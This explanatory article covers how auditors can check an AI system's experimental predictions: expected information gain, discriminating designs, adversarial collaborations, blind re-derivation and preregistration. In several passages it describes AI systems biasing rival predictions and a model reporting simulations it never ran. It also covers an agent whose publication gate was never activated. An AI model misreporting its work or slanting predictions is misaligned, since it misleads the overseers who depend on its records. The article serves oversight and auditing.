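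Bell curves can also be far too confident about extreme readings. With these two curves, a reading of 50% favours inhibition by more than 100 million to 1. That figure is not credible, because the chance that someone spoiled the sample is much greater than one in 100 million. A system that submits curves should reserve a few percent of the probability for such accidents and spread it over a wide range of readings. When nobody knows the noise well enough to draw a curve, listing five or six outcomes with a probability for each is a reasonable compromise.

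### Expected information gain

Before approving the experiment, the auditor should check that the predictions differ enough for the result to be informative. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, derived the standard measure of how informative an experiment is from Claude Shannon's work on information. He intended it for experiments done to learn about the world rather than to reach a decision.

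The calculation uses entropy, which measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is. For each outcome, one multiplies the probability by the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by that probability, and then adds up the results. The unit is the bit. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin toss 1 bit, and a choice among three equally probable outcomes 1.58 bits. Then:

Expected information gain = entropy of the overall forecast − average entropy of the rivals' predictions

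The average weights each rival by the probability the system gives it. The overall forecast is uncertain both because it is unclear which rival is true and because each rival leaves the result partly open. Subtracting the average entropy removes the second source of uncertainty, leaving only the uncertainty about the result that comes from not knowing which rival is true.

In the catalyst example, the rivals have equal probabilities, so the overall forecast for a fall is halfway between 0.80 and 0.10, which is 0.45. The other outcomes work the same way:

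| | Falls | Unchanged | Rises | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product inhibition | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Catalyst death | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Overall forecast | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.075 | 1.31 |

The three outcomes contribute 0.45 × 1.15 = 0.52, 0.475 × 1.07 = 0.51 and 0.075 × 3.74 = 0.28 bits to the entropy of the overall forecast, which totals 1.31 bits. The average entropy of the two predictions is 0.90 bits. The expected information gain is therefore 1.31 − 0.90 = 0.41 bits.

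An experiment here can yield at most 1 bit of information, because the system has only 1 bit of uncertainty about which of two equally probable hypotheses is true. It would yield the full bit only if no outcome were possible under both hypotheses.

The same number can be calculated starting from the hypotheses, as *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) notes. Before the run, the uncertainty about which rival hypothesis is right is 1 bit. Afterwards it would be 0.50 bits if the rate fell, 0.63 if it stayed the same and 0.92 if it rose. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.59 bits, which is 0.41 less than before the run.

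If the system moved a tenth of its probability, taken equally from the two rivals, to "none of these hypotheses", and that option gave each outcome equal probability, the figure would fall only from 0.41 to 0.40. If the system instead kept the original probabilities but submitted the two bell curves rather than three outcomes, the figure would rise from 0.41 to about 0.54, because sorting readings into three groups discards about a quarter of the information.

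### When to send an experiment back

If the rivals make identical predictions for an experiment, its expected information gain is 0, as it would be if the system proposed only to repeat the original run. The auditor should send the experiment back before anyone uses laboratory time on it.

One can often spot the problem from the likelihood ratios, without any logarithms. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, argues that, costs aside, every acceptable measure of an experiment's information is a measure of how much its likelihood ratios vary. In the catalyst record, the likelihood ratio of inhibition to death is 8 for a fall, about 0.19 for no change and 0.5 for a rise. If all three were close to 1, no result could strongly favour either hypothesis.

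If blocking is weak, causing a 3% slowdown, and readings scatter with a standard deviation of 5%, each reading would provide only about 0.06 bits. With a 50% slowdown, each would provide almost the full bit. The system therefore has to state its uncertainty honestly as well as the two central values.

The figure also depends on how sure the system already is. If it gave inhibition a probability of 0.9, the figure for the same experiment would be 0.15 bits out of a possible 0.47. A low figure might mean only that the system already gives one hypothesis a high probability. To check whether the predictions differ, the auditor should repeat the calculation with equal probabilities for the rivals.

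With three or more hypotheses, the overall expected information gain can look acceptable even when two of them make the same prediction, so the auditor should calculate it for each pair. Suppose the system adds the hypothesis that the product slowly destroys the catalyst. This would not affect the first few minutes of the reaction, so the system gives the same probabilities as for a catalyst that deactivates by itself. If all three hypotheses are equally probable, the expected information gain is 0.37 bits overall but 0 between the two deactivation hypotheses. Recording a second quantity, such as how long the catalyst takes to lose half its activity, would help distinguish these two, because added product should shorten that time only if it destroys the catalyst.

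An experiment can be a good first step even if it only separates groups of hypotheses. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) studies how an AI system should choose questions to clarify a user's request. It shows that if all the candidates are equally probable and each implies a definite answer, the best yes-or-no question divides them in half. With 20 equally probable mechanisms, such a question yields 1 bit of information, and telling all 20 apart takes at least five questions. Two hypotheses with identical predictions are a reason to reject the experiment only if the system claims it will separate them.

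No single threshold for expected information gain suits every experiment, because one that offers little information may still be worth running if it takes little time and money. Kobalczyk and colleagues subtract the expected cost of an answer from its expected information gain. Someone then has to decide how much a bit is worth, which depends on what people will do with the answer. The catalyst run might take an afternoon and offer 0.41 bits, while isolating the used catalyst and identifying what became of it might take two weeks and offer 0.8. The catalyst run is the better choice for a chemist who is merely curious, but a company about to buy equipment that removes the product as it forms might prefer the two-week analysis.

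Averaging over several cheap runs reduces random noise, but it can't always replace a better run. If the main doubt is whether the added product was pure, ten runs from the same bottle will all share any impurity.

### Designs that discriminate between models

The same measure can help the system choose an experiment. *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models* (Box and Hill, 1967) describes a procedure for investigators who have several possible mechanisms, each with its own mathematical model. After every experiment, the investigators calculate which conditions would best discriminate between the models and use those conditions for the next one. Hunter and Reiner had suggested two years earlier measuring where the predictions are furthest apart. Box and Hill objected that this ignores uncertainty in the predictions and measurements, and they used the expected reduction in entropy instead.

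The exact reduction was hard to calculate at the time, so they maximised an upper bound on it. In *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968) found it strange to maximise an upper bound rather than a lower one. They also warned that the bound can favour experiments that mostly yield information about hypotheses that earlier data have almost ruled out. For the catalyst record, the bound is 0.93 bits, more than twice the true figure of 0.41. An auditor with a table of outcomes can easily calculate the exact value, so has no reason to use the bound.

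The procedure can still save a lot of work. In one simulation by Meeter and colleagues, the task was to find the one coin out of 12 that came up heads 45% of the time instead of 50%. Choosing each coin at random took about 24,200 tosses on average before the evidence was strong enough to stop. Choosing each coin by Box and Hill's criterion, which in this case agreed with a rival method, took about 6,100 tosses.

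Nobody can calculate expected information gain for every conceivable experiment. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), a language model therefore proposes a limited number of experiments, and a program ranks them by expected information gain. In a test where the system helped customers shop, it chose more informative questions than language models did without the ranking.

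The best-performing method in the catalysis benchmark by Kuroki and colleagues also ranked possible experiments this way. To save computing time, it treated each mechanism's estimated rate constants as exact and left noise out of the simulated results, so its figures were approximate. They also came from fitted reaction models, not from an agent's judgment.

More information does not always mean a better chance of reaching the right conclusion. *Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design* (2019) points out that Box and Hill's criterion can rank one design above another that is more likely to give the right answer whichever hypothesis is true.

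In the catalyst example, a chemist who always picks the hypothesis that the result favours will be right 85% of the time after the run with added product. Suppose an alternative test identifies the cause with certainty half the time and reveals nothing otherwise. It provides 0.5 bits, compared with 0.41 for the added-product run, but a chemist who has to guess whenever it fails will be right only 75% of the time. The alternative may still be preferable if the chemist can wait and try again, because any answer it gives is certain.

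### How far to trust the figure

The reliability of the expected information gain depends on the accuracy of the probabilities in the record, which the system itself supplies. If the system swapped its two predictions, the figure would still be 0.41 bits. A system could also raise the figure by writing more extreme probabilities. The auditor should therefore question an experiment with a low figure, but should not treat a high figure as proof that the experiment is good.

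The auditor should also get all the probabilities for a record in one conversation, because probabilities given in separate conversations can be inconsistent. Filbry and colleagues asked three language models about related future events and checked whether the answers broke basic rules of probability, such as the rule that the chances of all possible results add up to 1. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the models broke the rules in more than half of the 30 scenarios in almost every comparison. When they asked the questions together, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in about 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in only one.

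Consistent probabilities may still be wrong. Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models could update their beliefs about which class an invented protein belonged to. In the simpler version, newer models with reasoning switched on came very close to the exact answer. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well when it could run code. When it couldn't, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had not run.

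In both versions, however, the models received exact numerical descriptions of how each class's hidden attributes vary and how the measurements depend on those attributes. They had to combine the two to calculate how probable each measurement was for each class. The test shows that they can do this, using code when the calculation requires simulation, but not that they can turn a hypothesis stated in words into numbers of this kind, as the prediction record requires.

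Choosing experiments by what the listed hypotheses predict can also steer the system away from evidence for an explanation missing from the list. When the system in *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) has low confidence in its leading hypothesis, it chooses experiments by how much its hypotheses' predictions differ. In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, Cang (2026) examined how this approach can go wrong. Two AI agents tried to discover an equation over 12 rounds of experiments, but the starting data missed a narrow peak in the curve. The simple equations that fitted those data made similar predictions where the peak was, so choosing experiments by the differences between predictions favored measurements elsewhere.

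GPT-6.1-Sol followed the disagreements closely. It measured in the peak region in only one of 32 trials and never recovered the correct equation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed them less closely, reached the region in 19 trials and recovered the equation in seven. Randomly chosen points would have reached the region in about 82% of trials.

Calculating the expected information gain might have exposed the problem. Before GPT-6.1-Sol reached the peak region, its three leading equations typically differed by at most 0.68 times the standard deviation of the noise. For two equally probable equations that far apart, the expected gain from an experiment with two measurements is only about 0.15 bits. When even the best available experiment has such a low expected gain, the system has probably learned most of what it can about its current hypotheses. Cang recommends spreading early measurements across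 wide gaps in the data and then following up anything unexpected. An auditor can apply this by reserving some runs for untested conditions, even where every listed hypothesis predicts the same result.

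## Deciding who states what each rival hypothesis predicts

Everything an auditor calculates from the record depends on what each rival is said to predict, and whoever writes those predictions may have a favourite. Suppose the system in the catalyst example has argued from the start that the catalyst is dying. It can exaggerate what product inhibition predicts by giving a fall in the rate a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.80, and each of the other outcomes 0.01. An unchanged rate would then favour catalyst death by 80 to 1, compared with about 5 to 1 under the original record. The exaggeration would also raise the expected information gain from 0.41 to 0.70 bits.

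A vague prediction weakens a rival in another way. If the system gives all three outcomes the same probability under inhibition, a fall in the rate favours inhibition by about 3 to 1 instead of 8 to 1. And if inhibition is false, the run can't show which version of its prediction was correct.

This can happen without dishonesty, because a system that has analyzed one explanation at length may have worked out the others in less detail.

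### One system, or one instance for each rival

The simplest arrangement is for the system to write every prediction itself. This takes almost no extra effort, and the probabilities are more likely to be consistent if they all come from one conversation. It is also the only arrangement that tests the system's own understanding, since a prediction for inhibition supplied by a chemist would reflect what the chemist knows.

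The auditor should therefore always collect the system's own predictions, even when someone else's will be used to decide which hypothesis the result supports. The other three arrangements are ways of getting predictions from someone else.

One option is to start a separate instance of the model for each rival and have it argue for that rival alone, so that every hypothesis gets the same effort. But copies of a model have the same gaps in their knowledge. A second copy of Mistral Large 3 might well have repeated the first copy's mistake about adding product in the kinetics benchmark. A model from a different developer is a better choice, though it may have learned the same errors from the same textbooks.

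Telling an instance to make its hypothesis win also gives it a reason to forecast the result instead of deriving what its hypothesis implies. If the advocate for inhibition suspects that the catalyst is really dying, its best strategy is to predict an unchanged rate, because then inhibition cannot lose. The auditor would notice that the two predictions match, but would still have no usable prediction for inhibition.

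A better instruction is to assume that the product blocks the catalyst and work out what the chemist would measure. The instances also need the same description of the procedure and the possible outcomes. Otherwise one may assume that the product is pure and another that the sample is contaminated, and their predictions will differ for reasons unrelated to the hypotheses.

### Computing the predictions

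When a hypothesis is written as a program that turns experimental conditions into results, anyone can run it to find out what it predicts. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King and colleagues, 2004) describes a laboratory robot built around this idea. The robot had to work out which yeast genes code for which enzymes in the pathway that makes the aromatic amino acids.

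The Robot Scientist used a logical model of the pathway, a network of chemicals connected by the enzymes that convert one into the next. Suppose a yeast cell turns chemical A into B, B into C, and C into an amino acid it needs. Researchers delete a gene, and the strain stops growing. Feeding the strain C should restore growth if the gene coded for the enzyme that makes C, but not if it coded for the enzyme that converts C into the amino acid. The software could deduce from the network what each hypothesis predicts.

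Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* gives short algorithms for the three ways of choosing the next experiment that the team compared. The robot's strategy picked the trial that minimised the expected cost of the experiments. The second picked the cheapest remaining trial, and the third picked one at random. The robot's strategy cost a third as much as picking the cheapest trial and a hundredth as much as picking at random.

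The robot's lead in accuracy was smaller. Hayadan, an Israeli science news site, reported 79.5% accuracy for the robot, 73.9% for cheapest-first and 57.4% for random choice, and said the cost savings were for reaching 70% accuracy. The 2004 paper also describes the strategy as competitive with human performance. According to lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the initial human trials involved nine graduates, so the comparison with people is rough.

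The experiment is good evidence for choosing trials by what the hypotheses predict. It is weaker evidence that the predictions were right, because the strategies chose trials differently but the software derived predictions the same way for all of them. The robot was also reconstructing parts of a pathway that biologists already understood.

The team's next system, a robot called Adam, had to find something new. *The automation of science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) reports that Adam generated and tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) explains how it derived the predictions. Adam started from a hypothesis such as "this gene codes for this enzyme" and used its model of yeast metabolism to infer that a particular nutrient would affect the growth of a strain without the gene.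 It then grew both that strain and ordinary yeast with and without the nutrient. The ordinary yeast served as a control, since a nutrient that helps all yeast gives no evidence about the missing gene.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes whose genes nobody had identified and confirmed 12. The researchers verified three of these conclusions by hand and found support for six more in the literature.

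But Adam also reached a conclusion that Sparkes and colleagues call incorrect. It predicted that a gene named YIL033C codes for a glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine, and tests with 11 nutrients appeared to confirm this. The gene turned out to code for part of a protein kinase, which helps regulate metabolism and could have produced the same growth pattern. Adam's deductions followed from its model, but the model did not include this kind of regulation, so Adam could not consider it as a rival hypothesis. Sparkes and colleagues add that the gene may have both functions.

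### Models written by language models

People had to write Adam's model of metabolism, but language models can now write candidate models, which makes computed predictions practical for many more hypotheses.

In *LLM-AutoSciLab*, a small language model suggests many mechanisms, and a larger one organises them into a main hypothesis and alternatives. Each hypothesis becomes a formula or a network, and a numerical program fits its constants to the data. The system can then calculate what each hypothesis predicts under any conditions it might test. After every experiment, it refits the leading mechanism to resampled versions of the data and reduces its confidence in that mechanism if the form or the predictions keep changing.

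On 57 simulated enzyme reactions, LLM-AutoSciLab recovered the correct formula in 35.1% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, its main language model, recovered none on its own. A conventional program for Bayesian experimental design scored 31.6%, but the two scores seem to cover different sets of tasks. The program's published averages are consistent with a set of 38 tasks, only 3 of them hard, while LLM-AutoSciLab's are consistent with all 57, including 21 hard ones. On the program's mix of difficulty, LLM-AutoSciLab would have scored about 32%, nearly the same as the program, but it would still have led on numerical accuracy by about 51% to 39%. The simulated results also had no noise, which makes differences between predictions easier to detect than in a laboratory.

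*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) limits the language model to proposing hypotheses. Other software fits each proposed model to the data, calculates its probability with a penalty for extra constants, and computes its predictions. If the best model fits badly or fails to predict a new result, the software prompts the language model for more candidates.

Murphy tested the agent on a version of the same enzyme benchmark, using GPT-5.6 Luna to propose models. The agent predicted reaction rates under new conditions more accurately than LLM-AutoSciLab did from the same number of measurements. The comparison covers 115 of 171 runs, because Murphy could not evaluate LLM-AutoSciLab at every stage of the others. Of the three reactions that Murphy shows in detail, the agent was more accurate on two, but on the third its error was 0.115, compared with 0.018 for LLM-AutoSciLab.

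Another of Murphy's comparisons is closer to the auditor's problem. He gave a language model the data that the agent had collected and asked it to forecast new results directly. The computed predictions were more accurate than its forecasts for enzymes, blood glucose in simulated patients and simulated nerve cells. Murphy points out that the agent also used numerical fitting and simulation, so the two methods did not have equal computing resources. The language model was also forecasting what would happen, whereas a prediction record must state what would happen if each rival hypothesis were true.

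Writing a hypothesis as a program still involves choices that can change its predictions. For the nerve cells, Murphy ran the same set of candidate mechanisms with and without random fluctuations in the ion channels. In one simulated cell, the normalised error was 0.38 with the fluctuations and 7.41 without. An auditor who saw only the second version might have rejected a good mechanism because of how someone had programmed it.

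A biased author can also hide an exaggeration in a formula's constants. With product inhibition, for example, adding an amount P of product reduces the rate to 1/(1 + P/K) of its usual value, where K is the amount of product that halves the rate. In the catalyst experiment, P is 0.5 if the starting amount of material is 1, so the rate falls below 90% of its usual value whenever K is less than 4.5.

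If the author lets K range from 0.05 to 50, with each tenfold interval equally probable, the probability of a fall is 0.65, ignoring measurement noise. If the author sets the upper limit at 5 instead, the probability is 0.98, as in the exaggerated record. Both programs use the same formula, so an auditor has to ask why the author chose those limits and whether they applied the same standard to the favoured hypothesis.

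### Asking people who hold the hypothesis

When a hypothesis has human proponents, they usually know it best, and if they approve a prediction in advance, they cannot easily complain later that an opponent misstated it. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design an experiment together and record what each side expects before anyone collects data.

One of the largest, run by the Cogitate consortium, tested two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) holds that a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network, in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important. Integrated information theory (IIT) holds that consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, and its proponents think the relevant network is mainly at the back of the brain.

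*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes how the two sides agreed on the predictions. A group met in early 2018 to list where the theories differ. Over the following months, three researchers worked with the leading theorists to specify the experiments and the expected results. They revised the plan after pilot studies and froze it before data collection began. They also noted in advance that some failed predictions would be less conclusive, because the limits of the methods might explain them.

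Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Researchers with no commitment to either theory recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Some participants were in a brain scanner, some wore magnetic sensors around the head, and some were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull.

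| Question | GNWT's prediction | IIT's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which areas contain information about the picture? | The prefrontal cortex contains its category and orientation | The back of the brain contains the most, and prefrontal data add nothing | Both areas contained the category. Only the back clearly contained the orientation. Prefrontal data added nothing |
| What happens while the picture is visible? | A prefrontal burst when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The prefrontal burst came only at the start. Some activity at the back lasted, but information about orientation did not |
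| Which areas synchronise? | The prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | Those specialised areas and early visual areas, throughout | The agreed measure supported neither prediction |

Ferrante and colleagues think the most serious problem for GNWT is the missing burst at the end, and the most serious for IIT is the missing long-lasting synchrony. They declined to name a winner. The proponents wrote their own interpretations of the results, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that GNWT's proponents have published theirs.

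A proponent can accept every result in the table and still dispute what the results mean for the theory. Ferrante and colleagues explain that each theory has an abstract core and a proposal about which parts of the brain implement it. The experiment tested the proposals, so a theorist could change the proposed location and keep the core. The 2023 protocol already described IIT's claim about the back of the brain as an "auxiliary prediction". The consortium also agreed in advance that the locations where information about the pictures could be found would not decide whether IIT passed or failed.

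Settling that before the experiment was useful, because neither side could decide afterwards which failures counted. But the proponents left some of their predictions vague. In one passage of the protocol, GNWT predicts bursts after a picture appears "and possibly also during stimulus offset", meaning when the picture disappears. A prediction record would have replaced "possibly" with a probability. If the proponents had given the second burst a probability of 0.95, its absence would favour, by 20 to 1, a rival that rules the burst out. At 0.60, the ratio would be only 2.5 to 1.

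Human proponents also work slowly and are hard to find. Seven years passed between the first meeting and the published results, and an explanation that an AI system has just proposed has no established defenders.

### Blaming the hypothesis or an assumption

Philosophers call the difficulty behind this dispute the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. A hypothesis yields a prediction only together with auxiliary assumptions. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone doesn't identify which, so a defender of the hypothesis can always blame an assumption.

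The practical reply is to list the assumptions before the experiment and test them with controls. The two main failures in the Cogitate experiment show how much controls matter.

Poor sensitivity in the equipment or the analysis, which a defender of GNWT might suggest, is an unlikely explanation for the lack of a second burst. The same analysis of the electrodes inside the skull found the predicted pattern, a response at the start and another at the end, at ten places in visual areas. Prefrontal electrodes also responded strongly when the pictures appeared.

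The protocol's prediction of the second burst also assumed that participants consciously noticed the picture disappearing, and this assumption is harder to dismiss. A separate experiment with a surprise memory test confirmed that people had been conscious of the pictures, but remembering a face is weaker evidence of having noticed it vanish. Ferrante and colleagues reply that the change to a blank screen was a clear change in what participants experienced. A control testing whether participants noticed the disappearance would have left less room for dispute.

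The evidence against IIT's prediction of long-lasting synchrony is less secure. Only 12 of the electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. In the electrode data, the likelihood ratios in favour of no such synchrony ranged from 1.15 to 4.9, which is weak to moderate evidence. The magnetic sensor recordings, which do not depend on where surgeons place electrodes, also showed only brief synchrony, but the agreed measure is sensitive to noise in such recordings.

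The consortium then tried a second measure of how activity in different areas varies together. With this measure, the consortium again found only brief connections with the early visual areas, contrary to IIT, but did find the prefrontal connections that GNWT predicted. Ferrante and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory because they turned to it after the agreed measure had supported neither theory. New experiments can test such explanations properly. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice. Animal studies can include recordings from single neurons, which the human experiment lacked.

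A chemist can calculate the value of a control in the catalyst example. Suppose there is a 15% chance that product from an old bottle has degraded into something that doesn't bind to the catalyst. If the product is intact and inhibition is true, the probability that the rate falls is 0.94. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.94 gives the 0.80 in the record. If the rate doesn't fall, the result favours catalyst death by 4.5 to 1, but a defender of inhibition can reasonably attribute the result to degraded product. If the chemist first tests the product and reduces the chance of degradation to 1%, the same result favours catalyst death by about 13 to 1.

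No list of assumptions will be complete, as Adam's missing kinase shows. If someone thinks of a good objection after seeing the result, the auditor should record it as a new hypothesis with its own prediction for another experiment, and still count the original prediction as failed.

### Checking a derivation before the run

A second party can check the predictions, whoever wrote them, by deriving them again without seeing the first version. The checker might be a specialist, a model from another developer or, if the hypothesis can be simulated, someone who writes a new program to simulate it. Reading the first version beforehand would make the check much weaker, because it is easy to accept an argument that is already written.

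1. The auditor gives the checker the procedure, the quantity to measure, the possible outcomes and a short statement of each hypothesis. The system's probabilities and reasoning stay out, along with any sign of which hypothesis it favours.
2. The checker supposes that each hypothesis is true in turn and writes down the probability of every outcome, the reasoning that leads to it and the assumptions it needs.
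3. The auditor compares the two versions by calculating the likelihood ratio for each outcome. Comparing the probabilities by eye is not enough, since 0.01 and 0.15 look similar but can change a ratio fifteenfold.
4. If any ratio differs by more than a limit chosen in advance, such as a factor of three, the auditor shows each party the other's reasoning and asks them to find the step where they diverge.
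5. They agree on a version before the run. The auditor keeps the system's first version unchanged as evidence of how well it understood the hypotheses, and uses the agreed one to decide which hypothesis the result favours.

The checker should also derive the prediction of the hypothesis the system favours. Sending the checker only the rivals would reveal which hypothesis that is. A system that writes this prediction itself can also protect the hypothesis by making the prediction too vague to be proved wrong.

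Suppose the system has submitted the exaggerated prediction for inhibition, with 0.98 for a fall and 0.01 for no change. A chemist who has not seen it writes 0.75 for a fall, 0.20 for no change and 0.05 for a rise. An unchanged rate would then favour catalyst death by 80 to 1 on the system's figures and by 4 to 1 on the chemist's. When they compare their reasoning, they find that the system assumed the product binds tightly, which isn't part of the hypothesis. They can drop that assumption and agree on something close to the original 0.80, or they can split inhibition into two hypotheses, one with tight binding and one with loose.

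Other disagreements need different remedies. If the parties understood a hypothesis differently, its wording was ambiguous and someone has to rewrite it. If only one of them listed an assumption, such as the purity of the product, they should add it to the record and, if possible, run a control that tests it. The parties can just correct a mistake in reasoning, though it remains in the system's first version.

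Sometimes two competent people still disagree because nobody knows enough about the chemistry. The auditor can then calculate the likelihood ratios under both versions of the prediction. If every outcome would lead to the same conclusion either way, the experiment can go ahead. If not, changing the experiment may make the disagreement irrelevant, for example by adding enough product to slow the reaction even if the product binds loosely. Failing that, the record should include both versions and state which outcomes would leave the question open.

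Having a specialist fully check every hypothesis is expensive. In a long series of cheap experiments, the auditor can have software or a second model check all the records and send a random sample to a specialist. Records that could decide an important question should always go to the specialist.

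## Fixing the record before the experiment

Once the parties have agreed on the predictions, someone has to lock the record before the experiment starts. It isn't obvious why the order should matter, because a likelihood is the same number whether someone calculates it before or after the experiment.

### Why the date of a prediction matters

Philosophers discuss this question by distinguishing prediction from accommodation, which means building or adjusting a theory to fit a known result. Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism* reviews the main positions. Few philosophers accept the simplest one, that a result counts as a prediction only if the theory came first. Long before Einstein developed general relativity, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, yet physicists still took Einstein's explanation of the shift as strong evidence for his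 theory. A more popular view is that the theorist must not have used the result to construct the theory, and Einstein had not used Mercury's orbit to construct his.

The philosopher Alan Musgrave raised a difficulty for this view. Suppose two scientists independently arrive at the same theory, one by using results P and Q and the other by using only P. It would be odd if Q supported the theory for one scientist but not for the other. An auditor can mostly resolve this puzzle by separating evidence about the hypothesis from evidence about whoever proposed it. Q bears on the theory equally in both cases, but only the second scientist has shown an ability to predict Q.

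In an example from Patrick Maher, Peter correctly predicts 99 coin flips in advance, while Adel watches the flips and writes them down. Both then predict that the next flip will be heads. Most people would trust Peter far more, even though their lists are identical, because he evidently has a reliable method. Marc Lange replied that the difference disappears if the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails. Adel's prediction then seems as good as Peter's, because the pattern is so simple that it can hardly be an arbitrary list made to fit the flips.

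Hypotheses in a prediction record usually leave more room for fitting. Suppose the rate falls in the catalyst experiment, and a system that favours catalyst death writes its record afterwards. It could argue that the product probably binds loosely, so a fall had a probability of only 0.30 under inhibition. It could add that product samples are often impure, so a fall also had a probability of 0.30 under catalyst death. Both arguments are defensible, and together they reduce the likelihood ratio, which was 8, to 1, although the chemistry hasn't changed. A record dated before the experiment is evidence that the result did not influence the stated probabilities.

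A prediction that a program computes needs this protection less, though somebody could still choose the program's constants to suit the result. John Worrall's version of the philosophical view has the same implication, because he asks whether the theorist needed the result to settle some part of the theory. If the constants were not fixed until the result came in, the auditor cannot treat the program's output as a prediction, so the program and its constants have to be locked before the experiment too.

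Worrall's examples also help with hypotheses that someone repairs after a failed prediction. Philip Gosse reconciled a young earth with old-looking fossils by proposing that God had created the fossils too. He designed his theory to fit the fossils, so they are no new reason to believe in a young earth. The astronomer John Adams explained the odd motion of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet. But his repair also implied something new that others could check, and Galle then found Neptune with a telescope. In the audit, likewise, the result that prompted a repair doesn't support the repaired hypothesis, but the next experiment can.

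### Locking the record

1. The system submits the record and the analysis program as one file. The auditor checks that a laboratory can carry out the procedure as written.
2. The auditor computes a cryptographic hash of the file.
3. The auditor deposits the file or its hash with a third party, which issues a dated receipt.
4. A gate, meaning a check in the software that controls the experiment, refuses to start the run unless it finds a receipt for that run.
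5. Anyone who changes the record before the run deposits a new version with the reason for the change. The old version stays on file.
6. The laboratory logs every run that it starts, including runs that it later voids.

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a standard program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash from a file of any length. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing one number from 0.80 to 0.81 produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so the third party can hold the hash without seeing the predictions. After the run, the auditor releases the record, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the file is unchanged. Holding only the hash is useful when the people running the experiment should not know the predictions, or when a company wants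 to keep its hypotheses private for a while.

A hash contains no date, so the date has to come from the third party. A hash can also fail to hide a very short record. If the file contained only the word "falls", a technician could hash each of the three possible outcomes and see which hash matched. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this. The auditor must keep the original file, because saving it in another format changes the hash.

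Public registries issue dated receipts, and some can keep a deposit private for a limited time. A date from the researcher's own files is weaker evidence. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (Lu, 2026) relied on git, a program that stores successive versions of files. Git normally takes the date from the computer that saves the version, and the owner of a repository can rewrite its history. Lu acknowledges that the method depends on nobody having rewritten the history, and suggests signed versions or an outside timestamping service where readers have less reason for trust. The auditor needs the outside timestamp, because a signature shows who saved a version but doesn't establish when they saved it.

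### Amendments and void runs

Even a careful plan may need to change. Two of Lu's records specified a million tokens (short pieces of text) from part of a dataset, but that part contained only about 250,000. One of the records also named an AI model that does not exist, Qwen3-7B. A rehearsal that stopped just before the measurement would have exposed both mistakes in time to amend the records.

Nosek and colleagues distinguish changes to a study's plan made before anyone has seen the outcome from changes made afterwards. In one of their examples, a researcher plans to test 100 infants but can recruit only 60, and some of them fall asleep. Deciding how to handle the sleeping infants before looking at the results does not weaken the test. A later decision carries more risk of bias, though readers can at least assess the decision if the researcher reports it.

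In the audit, nobody may change the predictions once the outcome is known. If the analysis needs a late decision, the analyst can often make it blind. In the catalyst experiment, for example, the auditor could hand over the readings from both flasks without saying which one contained added product. The analyst could then decide how to handle an odd reading without knowing which hypothesis the decision would help.

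Human researchers often deviate from their plans, according to two studies that Choi cites, and a third found deviations most often in sampling plans and statistical analyses. Some deviations go unreported. In a sample of preregistered studies that Nosek and colleagues cite, 40% of the published papers left out at least one experimental condition, and 70% left out at least one outcome measure. The original plans made these omissions detectable, but someone had to compare the plans with the papers. An auditor should likewise compare the final report with the locked record line by line.

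The record lists the conditions that void a run, and the person or program applying them should do so without seeing the main result. In the catalyst experiment, they should see the temperature log and the run without added product, but not the run with added product. Suppose the catalyst is dying, in which case the record gives a fall in the rate a probability of 0.10. Someone who wants to see a fall, and finds a reason to void every other result, would then have a 41% chance of getting one within five attempts. The record should therefore limit the number of repeats, and the auditor should report how many runs were void and why.

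### A gate that nobody connected

Lu's study also shows why an auditor should test the gate. Over three months, an AI agent working mostly on its own examined five ideas from solid-state physics for compressing language models. It wrote the predictions, ran the experiments and judged the results. The project's gate was a program meant to block publication of a paper unless a prediction file predated the final experiment. When Lu checked in September 2026, none of the project's three settings files activated the program. Lu found no evidence that it had ever run, but could not rule it out because the program kept no log.

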